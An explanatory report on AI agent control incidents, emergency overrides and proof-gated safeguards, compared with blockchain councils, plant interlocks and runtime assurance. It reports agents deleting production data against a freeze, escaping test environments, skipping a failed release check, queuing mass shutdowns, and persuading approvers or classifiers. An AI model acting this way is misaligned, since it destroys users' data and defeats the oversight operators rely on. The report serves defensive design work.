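*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent can therefore cause a control incident without breaking through any technical barrier. The Replit deletion appears to fit this definition, because the agent violated an explicit freeze. The AWS disruption fits only if nobody told Kiro to delete the environment.

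Tests of newer models have found similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) explains that the agents did not have to escape from the test environment, because it gave them more access than the task required. However, according to Bhushan, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that models in its research evaluations had circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and accessed other organisations' systems. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments set up by third parties and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

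### What changes when an AI makes the request

A time limit that suits a person can be far too long for an agent. An administrator who types a command every 20 seconds can run 45 in 15 minutes. An agent that sends five commands a second can run 4,500 in that time, and ten such agents can run 45,000.

Suppose an agent takes r actions a second during a grant of t seconds, and each permitted action can do harm of at most h. If the grant also allows no more than m actions, the total harm is at most

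min(r × t, m) × h.

With only a time limit, the agent in the example could do up to 4,500h of harm. A limit of 20 actions reduces this to 20h, however fast the agent works.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take doesn't help if one action can destroy everything. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a company founder who posts as lifeof_jer, describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to a hosting provider. A credential that could not delete storage would have prevented the loss.

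An agent's grant therefore needs limits on the kind of action as well as on time and number. The limit on number should apply to effects rather than commands, because a single command can change one row of a database or a million. The payment agent might get 15 minutes to make at most 20 changes to one table, affecting no more than 100 rows in total, with no right to delete anything. It would have to ask for anything more, but if the limits are too tight, it will ask constantly, and the person who answers will soon approve everything.

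An agent can also write a persuasive, fluent and specific reason for any request, whether or not the request makes sense. When staff at a Norwegian hospital typed random characters as their reason for opening a record, a reviewer could at least see that they had not given one. An agent's unjustified request can lack any such sign, so an approver should check requests against something the agent did not write, such as an alert from a monitoring system or a customer's own report of a fault.

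Anthropic goes further and removes the agent's explanations before the classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught unwanted actions less reliably when it received the agent's messages and command results. But without this information, if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

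Personal penalties don't deter an agent the way they deter a person, since it has no job or reputation to lose. Reviewing its log is still useful because the operator can narrow its access, change its instructions or switch to another model. These corrections can reach every copy of the agent at once, which is an advantage over retraining a hospital's staff. But the copies also share faults, so a mistake that one makes may occur in a hundred other places before anyone reads the log.

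An organisation can still hold someone responsible for how much access the agent had. Doing so gives managers a reason to limit that access, but it requires a log that identifies the agent and the person who delegated the work to it. If an agent runs under an administrator's account, the administrator may be blamed for a command they never saw.

### Should an agent be able to declare an emergency?

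Suppose the payment system stops at two in the morning, the approver is asleep, and an agent is on call instead of the administrator. The best argument for giving the agent break-glass access is speed. It could start the repair within seconds, whereas Rogers staff took more than two hours to reach their operations centre. An agent also has no neighbours whose records it might look up out of curiosity, and it can record every command. If a tired administrator who can't reach a colleague is allowed break-glass access, it may seem odd to refuse it to an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

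One objection is that the agent would judge its own request. People who break the glass do this too, but they usually expect to answer for it, and an agent doesn't fear the consequences. The agent may also have caused the emergency, in which case its understanding of the system is probably wrong. An attacker could plant a false report of an emergency in something the agent reads, and would then need to fool only the agent.

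Agents have also tried to waive checks without any emergency. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a check failed before a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped it. The agent was apparently trying to finish its task, which is also why most people override controls. An agent that meets many more checks in a day than a person does would have many more chances to treat one as an obstacle.

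Even if agents rarely declare false emergencies, the false ones could therefore outnumber the real ones. Suppose gates block a company's agents 10,000 times a month, and ten of these blocks happen in real emergencies. If the agents recognise all ten but also wrongly declare an emergency in 1% of the other cases, they will break the glass about 110 times, about 100 of them by mistake. Allowing this is worthwhile only if waiting in a real emergency does at least ten times as much harm as an unnecessary override. That may be true when the override restarts a server, but it is much less likely when the override gives full control of a database.

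Only people can make exceptions in He and Yu's design and in Claude Code's auto mode. In He and Yu's design, the agent can't reach the break-glass accounts. In auto mode, the agent can ask the user for permission after a block but can't grant it itself. These rules are sensible for powerful access, but they don't help the payment company while everyone is asleep.

The company could instead approve a few emergency actions in advance. If a separate monitoring system confirmed that payments were failing, the agent could switch to a standby database once, but would have to wake the administrator at the same time. It could not edit tables or delete anything. This arrangement resembles Brucker and Petritsch's emergency levels, with the monitoring system rather than the agent activating the level. It is just-in-time access with automatic approval. It is probably the best option for faults the company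 can foresee, but an unfamiliar fault would still need a person.

Letting an agent declare an emergency only to stop something, such as a suspicious payment or a faulty program, is often safer, but stopping things can also do damage. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An agent with an unrestricted right to stop things in an emergency could have gone ahead, so that right needs limits on what the agent may stop and how much of it.

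## What does an override do to a proof-based guarantee?

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approver, lets some dangerous commands through because it relies on a model's judgement. A stricter gate would allow an agent's most powerful actions only with a mathematical proof that they are safe. Fatigue and pressure from a manager don't affect a proof checker. But it can block an action that somebody urgently needs, and the organisation then has to decide whether anyone may overrule it.

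### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of designs that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. They argue that tests alone can't provide one, because testers may miss a serious fault. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

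The guarantee has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. In the payment example, it would cover the database, its backups, the queue of payments and what each command does to them. It can include uncertainty, such as a 1% chance that a copy fails. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might forbid deleting any payment record that has no backup. The verifier determines whether an action meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible, or only that its probability is below some limit.

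Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. An untrusted agent can therefore search for the proof, and a small trusted program can check it.

Writing the specification is harder. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model how advice affects people's lives. Proofs are more promising for narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This is a good reason to require proofs only for high-consequence actions, even though Dalrymple and colleagues would have a verifier approve everything the AI does.

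In a proof-gated payment system, the company might list the actions that need a proof, such as deleting data, changing tables and moving money. The agent can read logs without a proof, but to take a listed action it must submit the exact command with a proof. The checker tests the proof against the specification and the current state of the database, and the system runs the command only if the proof is valid. The list matters as much as the proofs, because the agent could delete data without a proof if the list omitted a command that deletes data.

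### Proof gates in 2026

Researchers have built gates of this kind for narrow properties. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used the program verifier Dafny to prove that PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, produces only effects that its policy allows. Their proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so it holds however the model behaves. This approach suits rules about network access or deleting files, but it can't establish that an agent is telling the truth.

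*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that checks each action with a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy logical conditions. The gate allows an action if the solver finds at least one case in which the current state, the action and the safety rules are consistent. This is weaker than proving that no case breaks the rules, unless the state and the action are fully specified. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach a short cryptographic proof to selected actions, such as approving an invoice. A checker could then verify that the action meets the rules, in some versions without seeing private data.

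The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59m programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024), describes a plan to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" that would check proofs about an autonomous AI system before anyone deployed it, perhaps to balance an electricity grid. Another aim of the programme was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

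The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less need to train specialised ones. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which replaced the original thesis in May 2026, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely and moves £18m into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency has dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents. The tools may still make proof gates practical, but the programme's main aim is no longer to show that a gatekeeper can run a power grid.

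### Why a proof gate refuses a needed action

If the payment database is damaged overnight and the on-call agent proposes a repair that would work, the gate might still refuse it.

The agent may not find a proof in time, or there may be none to find. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any checkable set of rules that never passes an unsafe program must also fail to pass some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. A reliable gate can never certify this program, so the program never does the forbidden thing and is safe. Such cases are contrived. Among 483,641 programs of at most four instructions, methods that never gave a wrong answer settled the safety of 98.2%. But a database repair could be much harder to prove safe.

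An override can help here if someone has other evidence that the repair is safe, such as a successful trial on a copy of the database. The company would do better to prove a few emergency actions safe in advance, such as switching to a standby database. Pérez-Acle shows that a gate needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, even if the list leaves out some safe actions.

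The case for an override is strongest when the checker is down, because the gate then blocks a repair whether or not it is safe. But the checking program is so small that a company can cheaply keep spare copies on separate machines. The live information that the gate needs about the database is harder to duplicate.

The specification may not allow for a necessary repair. If it bans all changes to payment tables at the end of the quarter, no proof exists that a repair to those tables complies, however long the agent searches. Someone who knows why the company made the rule can sensibly override it once. If nobody then corrects the specification, the next such repair will need an override too.

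An override is most dangerous when the world model is wrong. Suppose the model assumes the standby database is up to date, but the standby stopped receiving copies hours ago. The gate may refuse a useful repair to the main database because switching to the standby looks safer. An administrator whose dashboard uses the same faulty data may be just as wrong as the model. Forcing an action through before anyone understands the error could destroy the only good copy. If an engineer inspects the standby directly and finds the error, correcting the model and running the proof again is usually safer than overriding the gate.

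AI can now write machine-checked proofs that once took specialists much work, so such proofs have become far more available. This should make it rarer for an agent to run out of time before proving an action safe, but it doesn't correct a bad specification or a false world model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI to make formal verification practical at larger scale, but not to eliminate all risks. Ammann warns that as proofs get easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

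### What the theorem covers

The theorem behind a proof gate guarantees that an action meets the specification if the action passes the gate and the world model and other assumptions are correct. An overridden action hasn't passed, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Moon and Varshney make this condition explicit by assuming "effect exclusivity", which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the verified interface.

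An override can also undermine later proofs. Moon and Varshney prove their result step by step. The real system starts in a state that matches the model, and each verified action preserves the match. If an administrator changes the system in some other way, it may no longer match the model.

For example, suppose the administrator uses an override to delete an old backup and free disk space. An hour later, the agent tries to delete a payment record. The world model still lists the backup, so the agent finds a valid proof that the deletion is safe, and the company loses the record. The gate worked correctly before and after the override. To prevent such losses, the company would have to inspect the system after every override and update the model before the gate approves another action.

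### How much risk overrides add

Let p be the chance that an action causes serious harm after passing the gate, and h the chance that an overridden action does. If a share f of all actions goes through by override, the average risk per action is

(1 − f)p + fh.

A proof doesn't make p zero, because the specification, the world model or the checker may be wrong. As an illustration, suppose p is 0.000001, or one in a million, and h is 0.01, or one in a hundred. If people override the gate for one action in 1,000, then f is 0.001 and the total is

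0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011.

This is about eleven times p. Although 99.9% of actions have a valid proof, the other 0.1% cause about ten elevenths of the risk.

For overrides to add no more than p, fh must be no more than about p, so f must be at most

p ÷ h = 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one action in 10,000.

The effect builds up over many actions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the total risk over 100,000 actions, calculated the same way and assuming the actions are independent.

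| Share overridden | Risk per action | Chance of no serious harm in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | p | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 times p | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 times p | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 times p | Less than 0.01% |

Better proofs barely reduce the total risk when most of it comes from overrides. If people override one action in 1,000, reducing p to zero would cut the total risk by only 9%, while halving the number of overrides would cut it by about 45%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever fh is much larger than p. Staff at one Norwegian hospital used an exception for about 15% of the documents they opened. Most of those exceptions were probably harmless, but a proof gate with that override rate would provide little protection against dangerous actions.

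### Why overridden actions are riskier

The formula treats h as fixed, but people override a gate only after it has refused an action, and a working gate refuses nearly all unsafe actions. Suppose agents propose a million actions, of which 1,000 are unsafe. If the gate refuses all 1,000 and 1% of the 999,000 safe ones (9,990), about 9% of the refused actions are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of the proposed ones.

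To bring h down to 1%, the people deciding on overrides would have to recognise about 90% of the unsafe actions while allowing all the safe ones. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An administrator with a real emergency would probably be more careful, but closing such a large gap would be hard in the middle of the night.

Better provers make each refusal more likely to be right. If the gate wrongly refused only 0.1% of safe actions, about half of the refused actions would be unsafe. Staff who had got used to overriding a gate that often refused safe actions might keep the habit after an upgrade, when overrides would be much more dangerous.

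Emergencies also raise h directly. The system is in an unusual state, which the world model may not cover and the administrator may never have seen. People have less time to check a command, and the commands that might fix a serious fault tend to be powerful. An attacker may have disabled the checker to make someone use the override.

### Stopping an action and forcing one through

An override to act runs an action that the gate has not passed, while an override to stop halts or blocks one that it has. Stopping is usually safer. If the specification only forbids things, halting the agent can't violate it. For example, an agent that is forbidden to delete files can't delete any once it has stopped. Stopping may also be the only defence when a wrong specification or world model has let a harmful action through. A company can therefore let many people stop an agent but very few force an action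 through.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal governance of AI agents, argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent. The payment company should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access rather than rely on telling it to stop, since Replit's agent ignored that kind of instruction. The paper also warns of agents that obey too readily. If the payment agent stops for anyone who sends it a message, an outsider could halt the company's payments.

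Stopping an agent takes time. In the Sovereign Execution Broker, He and Yu's design in which an agent has no credentials of its own, an operator can cancel all outstanding approvals by advancing a single counter. In tests, the broker took up to 5.2 seconds to start rejecting everything, long enough for an agent completing five approved actions a second to finish 26. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a companion paper about the system that issues the approvals, adds a way to suspend a whole category of actions, but acknowledges that neither method undoes completed actions.

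Blocking one step can be worse than halting everything. Suppose the agent is approved to move payments to the standby database and then shut down the main one. If someone blocks the move but not the shutdown, the company has no working database. The proof that the shutdown was safe assumed that the move had already happened, so an operator who blocks one step should also cancel every approval that depends on it.

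Even a complete halt is dangerous when safety requires the system to keep doing something. If the agent stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They propose a backup system that takes over and brings the car to a safe state. Because the backup runs when the main system's assumptions may have failed, they give it a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The payment company could similarly have a simple program that finishes or reverses any half-completed transfer before the agent's access ends.

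### Does break-glass access weaken the theorem?

In June 2026, He and Yu published a design for a system that has break-glass access. They prove a theorem that an agent can't change a live system without a certificate that passes the broker's checks. Their proof goes through the ways an agent might get around the broker and shows that a check or an assumption rules out each one. The certificates record that another system approved a change, not that the change is safe, but the question about overrides is the same.

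One of those assumptions is that emergency accounts lie outside the agent's path and share no credentials with it. He and Yu therefore conclude that break-glass access "does not weaken Theorem 1". This is correct as a statement about the theorem, because the theorem limits what an agent can do and an administrator with an emergency account is not an agent.

The claim isn't true of the safety of the whole system. A payment company's customers lose the same data whether an agent or an administrator deletes it. In the risk formula, keeping the emergency credentials from agents probably lowers f and perhaps h, but fh is still part of the total. He and Yu don't assume that administrators are trustworthy, and they mention malicious emergency overrides, but none of their fault tests involved misuse of an emergency account. They tested nine other kinds of failure and attack, with 1,000 cases of each,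 and the broker blocked every case.

An agent could also get an unapproved command through with a person's help. Suppose the broker rejects the agent's repair. The agent then explains the fault to a tired administrator and suggests a command, which the administrator pastes in after signing in to the emergency account. The theorem remains true because the agent never held the credentials, but its command ran without a certificate. Withholding credentials works much better if the administrator has another source of advice, such as a colleague or a written recovery procedure.

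It is also unclear how independent the override is of the broker. In He and Yu's discussion of emergencies, an operator signs an override request, and the broker verifies the signature and records the action. This override would help if the broker couldn't reach the service that tracks revoked certificates, but not if the broker itself was down. An account that works without the broker would solve that problem, but the broker couldn't record its use.

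*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* recommends keeping emergency actions inside the gate, because an override that bypasses it loses the evidence and identity checks needed for accountability. Emergency certificates would cover less and expire sooner than ordinary ones, and reviewers would have to replay the actions afterwards. This seems the better default, with a separate account used only when the gate fails.

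### Should a proof-gated system have no override?

If no override can permit an action, the term fh disappears. There are no emergency credentials to steal, no benefit to inventing an emergency, and no override that a manager could pressure an administrator into using.

A ban on overrides also helps organisations that don't trust one another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that proof certificates could let rival parties confirm that each is keeping to an agreement, much as inspections have supported nuclear treaties. If one party can secretly override its own gate, the proof loses much of its value because the others have to trust that party again.

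But refusing a needed action can do harm too. Let w be the risk of leaving a refused action undone, measured like h. A ban on overrides changes the total risk to

(1 − f)p + fw,

which is an improvement only if w is less than h. For a DNA synthesiser, a wrong refusal usually delays an experiment, while a wrong approval could help someone make a pathogen, so a ban makes sense. The choice is harder for the payment company, whose customers may be unable to buy food while the database is down.

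The main objection to a ban is that people will build an unofficial override. There appears to be no study of this in proof-gated AI systems, but hospital staff have borrowed colleagues' passwords when access controls got in their way. Suppose a ban reduces overrides by 90%, but the remaining ones are secret and ten times as risky. The product fh is then unchanged, and the company no longer has a record of the overrides that occur.

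An administrator could also bypass a proof gate in ways that look legitimate. They could reclassify a table change as a low-consequence action, which needs no proof. They could also weaken the specification until the repair passes, or record a nonexistent backup in the world model. In the last two cases, the log would still show a valid proof. A company that bans overrides therefore has to control changes to the list of gated actions, the specification and the world model at least as strictly as it controls the actions themselves.

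The company could instead offer an official override that waives only part of the specification. The emergency system designed by Muslim and Grégoire is similar in that it limits what a clinician can see. In the payment example, an override could waive the end-of-quarter rule but still require a proof that the repair deletes nothing and changes at most 100 rows. If this reduced h from 0.01 to 0.001, people could override one action in 1,000, instead of one in 10,000, before overrides added more than p to the total. The company would still need a spare checker, because a partial override still requires a program to check the remaining proof.

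## How do systems that already require proofs or interlocks handle emergencies?

Most proof gates for AI agents are still designs, but other industries have run strict automatic checks for years and have had to decide who may overrule them. Some blockchains accept a change only if it passes a mathematical check, but let a committee intervene. Chemical plants let technicians bypass automatic shutdowns. Some aircraft carry a simple, verified program that takes over when a pilot or a more complex program gets into trouble.

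### Rollups: a proof gate with a committee behind it

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, and it can also run programs called contracts. Space on it is scarce, so networks called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum.

Suppose 1,000 people make payments on a rollup. The operator works out everyone's new balance and sends Ethereum a short fingerprint of the balances, called a state root. On one type of rollup, the operator must also send a validity proof, which shows that applying those payments to the old balances under the rollup's rules gives the new ones. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof, which takes much less work than repeating the payments, and rejects the update if the proof is invalid. "Optimistic" rollups instead accept an update unless someone proves it wrong during a challenge period, typically about a week.

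The mathematics behind validity proofs is getting stronger. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security foundations* (2025) set development teams a target of 128-bit provable security by the end of 2026, meaning an attacker would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts to forge a proof. But a programming mistake in the checker could still let a false proof through, and so could anyone who can replace the checker. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, points out that an attacker who controlled a rollup's contracts could update the checker to accept any proof and take all the users' money.

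Most rollups therefore have a security council, a group of people who can change the contracts if enough of them sign. L2BEAT, a research organisation that monitors rollups, uses *The Stages Framework* to grade them, partly by how far the council can overrule the proof.

| Stage | When people can overrule the proof system | Time for users to leave before other upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few people have full control | None required |
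| 1 | At least 75% of the council agrees | 7 days |
| 2 | Only when software on the blockchain detects an error | 30 days |

At Stage 1, slightly more than a quarter of the council can uphold the proof system's answer by refusing to sign. At Stage 2, the council can act if, for example, the checker accepts two contradictory proofs, since at least one must be false. The council doesn't decide whether there is an emergency at this stage. According to growthepie's *ethereum l2 maturity stages*, very few rollups had reached Stage 2 as of 2026.

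L2BEAT's stages measure how much users have to trust particular people, not how many bugs the code has, so a rollup at a higher stage is not necessarily safer. L2BEAT warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 project with an experimental proof system.

### Buterin's calculation

Whether to trust the council or the proof system depends on which is more likely to fail. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin compares the two numerically. He assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong changes and failing to sign right ones. The Stage 0 council requires signatures from four of its seven members, and the Stage 1 council requires six of eight.

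Let q be the chance that the proof system fails. At Stage 0 the council decides everything, so the rollup fails if at least four of the seven members are broken. The probability of that is 0.002728, whatever q is. At Stage 2, in this model, the council has no role and the rollup fails with probability q.

Stage 1 can fail in two ways. The proof system may fail when at least three of the eight members are broken, leaving too few to correct it. Or at least six may be broken, in which case they can force a wrong answer through by themselves. The total is

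0.03809q + 0.0000234.

| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 fails | Stage 1 fails | Stage 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27% | 0.76% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Setting the formulas equal shows that Stage 0 is safest if q is above about 7.1%, Stage 2 if q is below about 0.0024%, and Stage 1 everywhere in between. A council that can overrule the proof system is useful when the proofs are mediocre but becomes the main danger once they are very good.

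The lower figure depends heavily on council members failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that one event, such as a court order or a flaw in the members' signing devices, breaks the whole council at once. Stage 2 then becomes the safest choice once q falls below about 1%, roughly 400 times the earlier threshold. Buterin acknowledges that members could collude or be hacked in the same way. Stage 1 rules are meant to reduce this risk by requiring that enough members to block a decision come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.

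The proof system can also combine several methods. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin proposes using a validity proof, an optimistic challenge game and a calculation on tamper-resistant hardware, and requiring two of the three to agree. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least two failing would be about 0.03%. That is slightly better than Stage 1 with a single proof system that has a 1% chance of failing, and it leaves the council with little to do except break ties.

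Critics told Buterin that six of eight people might not sign quickly enough when there is a critical bug. He suggested letting any one member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others organise, though changing the result would still take six.

A council can also disappear, and if only the council can lift a pause, users' money might stay frozen permanently. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposes requiring Stage 1 rollups to protect users against this, for example with pauses that expire automatically. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on the Starknet rollup's forum, argues for leaving that requirement to Stage 2.

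### What Arbitrum's council did

Arbitrum One, an optimistic rollup, has an elected council of 12. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows nine members to change the software immediately, but only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that threatens the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the chain. Afterwards the council must publish a report justifying what it did. Holders of the ARB token can vote to restrict or abolish this power, but such a vote normally needs at least 42 days to take effect.

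Several uses clearly fit this purpose. In September 2024 the Arbitrum Security Council fixed flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from transacting, according to its *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024). In May 2026 it dealt with a flaw that let anyone cut the link through which token holders' votes take effect on Ethereum. According to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the fix blocked one command and did not affect users' transactions.

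The freeze of April 2026 is harder to justify. Thieves had taken about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and 30,766 ETH (Ethereum's currency) linked to the theft was at an address on Arbitrum. It was worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). In *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a statement with the same title as the one in May, the council says it temporarily changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum to send a message that appeared to come from the thief. The message moved the money to an address from which only a further governance action could release it. The council then restored the original contract. It dates the freeze to the night of 21 April, but The Block reported it at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st, so it must have happened on the night of the 20th.

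Arbitrum's proof system did not protect against this, because it checks whether the rollup processed its messages correctly, and the rollup correctly processed the message the council had forged.

The freeze probably went beyond the purpose of the emergency power. Arbitrum was working as designed, and the theft had exploited a weakness elsewhere. The constitution lists a vulnerability only as an example of an emergency, so other events could qualify. But the council's statement describes how it moved the money without explaining why the theft threatened the chain. Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze. Several commenters also asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze and what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case.

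The decision about who should get the money went to a vote of token holders, not to the council. According to the proposal *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, a US court allowed a vote on moving the ETH to a company called Aave LLC, but the court's restraining notice would still apply to the ETH after the transfer.

Six months later, on 30 October, the council again froze assets, this time about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB after a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Binance asked token holders to return the assets, a process it expected to take about 49 days, and offered the council's members unlimited compensation for any legal liability. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote had reached its minimum turnout by December. Victims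 of large thefts now have a good reason to ask for another freeze, though two freezes don't make the practice routine.

The council also created a much narrower power. On 2 October 2026 it installed a guard that delays transfers from Arbitrum to Ethereum if the proof system accepts two contradictory answers to the same question. 채 (2026) explains in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* that the contract that controls the guard can only pause it. Arbitrum would keep processing payments during a delay, but withdrawals would wait until the council fixed the fault.

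On the same day, the council blocked the activation of new programs written for Stylus, an Arbitrum feature that accepts code in more programming languages, by raising the activation fee to an unpayable level. It was worried about increasingly sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. Existing programs kept running. The block had no end date, so developers with new programs could not tell how long they would have to wait.

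### Bypass switches in industrial plants

Many chemical plants have an automatic safety system that is separate from the one that runs the process. If a sensor detects that the pressure in a vessel is too high, a controller closes a valve to cut off the supply. Engineers call this an interlock. The valve generally fails closed, meaning it shuts if it loses power.

Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock to do ordinary work. A pump with a low-flow interlock could never start otherwise, because the flow begins at zero, so a timer can suspend the interlock for perhaps 30 seconds and then restore it. Without a bypass, testing the pressure sensor would shut down the plant, so a technician might use a key switch that takes one sensor out of service. If the vessel has three sensors and the system normally acts when two of them agree, the other two can still protect it.

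IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires plants to plan for the reduced protection during a bypass. Designers must set a maximum time in bypass, and the plant must control who can use the bypass switches and keep a log of bypasses. The plant may keep operating during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch a second pressure gauge, with orders to shut the plant down by hand if the pressure gets too high.

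A simple calculation shows why the time matters. The standard grades interlocks by how often they fail when needed, and the second of its four grades allows an average of less than one failure in 100 demands. Suppose an interlock fails in 0.2% of demands while it is in service and spends a share b of the year in bypass with nothing in its place. Its average chance of failure is

(1 − b) × 0.002 + b.

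With 88 hours of bypass a year, b is about 1% and the result is 1.2%, which is too high for the grade. The plant can be in bypass for only about 70 hours a year and still meet the grade. This is the same risk formula as for overrides, with hours in bypass instead of overridden actions, and a few hours without protection again account for most of the risk.

The calculation assumes that danger is no more likely during a bypass than at other times. In August 2008 an explosion killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, while operators were restarting a production unit. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operators had bypassed an interlock meant to keep concentrated methomyl, a pesticide, out of a vessel until it held enough hot solvent. The methomyl built up and decomposed in a runaway reaction.

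The Board's investigation, published in 2011, traced the bypass to an underpowered heater. Operators could not easily get the vessel to the required temperature, so they had become used to defeating the interlock during start-up. Managers had also begun the restart before staff had finished checking the equipment. A time limit on the bypass would have helped little, because the dangerous period was the start-up itself. A stronger heater would have removed the reason for the bypass, much as a better access rule removes the reason for an override in a hospital.

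### Runtime assurance: a fallback proved safe in advance

Runtime assurance avoids some overrides by preparing a safe alternative. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one is kept as a backup. A monitor selects which one is in control. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

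Let S be the set of situations from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The monitor passes on a command from the complex controller only if the system will still be in S at the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the system starts in S, each step keeps it there, so it stays safe whatever the complex controller commands. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the monitor, but not the complex controller.

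For example, suppose an AI drives a car at a steady 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres a second every second. The car travels 2 metres between checks and needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5)). The AI can therefore keep control until the gap is about 42 metres, when the simple controller has to brake.

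This guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the world. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 69 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road will start braking 42 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 45 kilometres an hour.

The US Air Force has used a similar idea in F-16 fighter jets since 2014. If an aircraft is about to fly into the ground and the pilot does not react, software rolls it upright and pulls it up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding collisions, so the software waits until almost the last moment, and the pilot can override it. The anti-stall software in the Ethiopian Airlines crash also took control from pilots, but it acted on faulty sensor readings, which shows that automatic takeovers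 depend on reliable evidence.

A fallback, such as the payment company's switch to a standby database, makes overriding a proof gate less urgent. Suppose leaving a refused repair undone has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and overriding the gate has a 1% chance, so overriding is better. A fallback that prevents the harm nine times out of ten cuts the 5% to 0.5%, which makes it better to accept the refusal.

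Some situations have no safe fallback. If the standby database is out of date, the company may lose payments whether or not it switches to it. A surgical robot cannot simply stop in the middle of an operation. The set S may also be so small that the complex controller would almost never be in control. Someone then has to choose between dangerous options, and may need an override to do it.

### What these limits would require of an AI system

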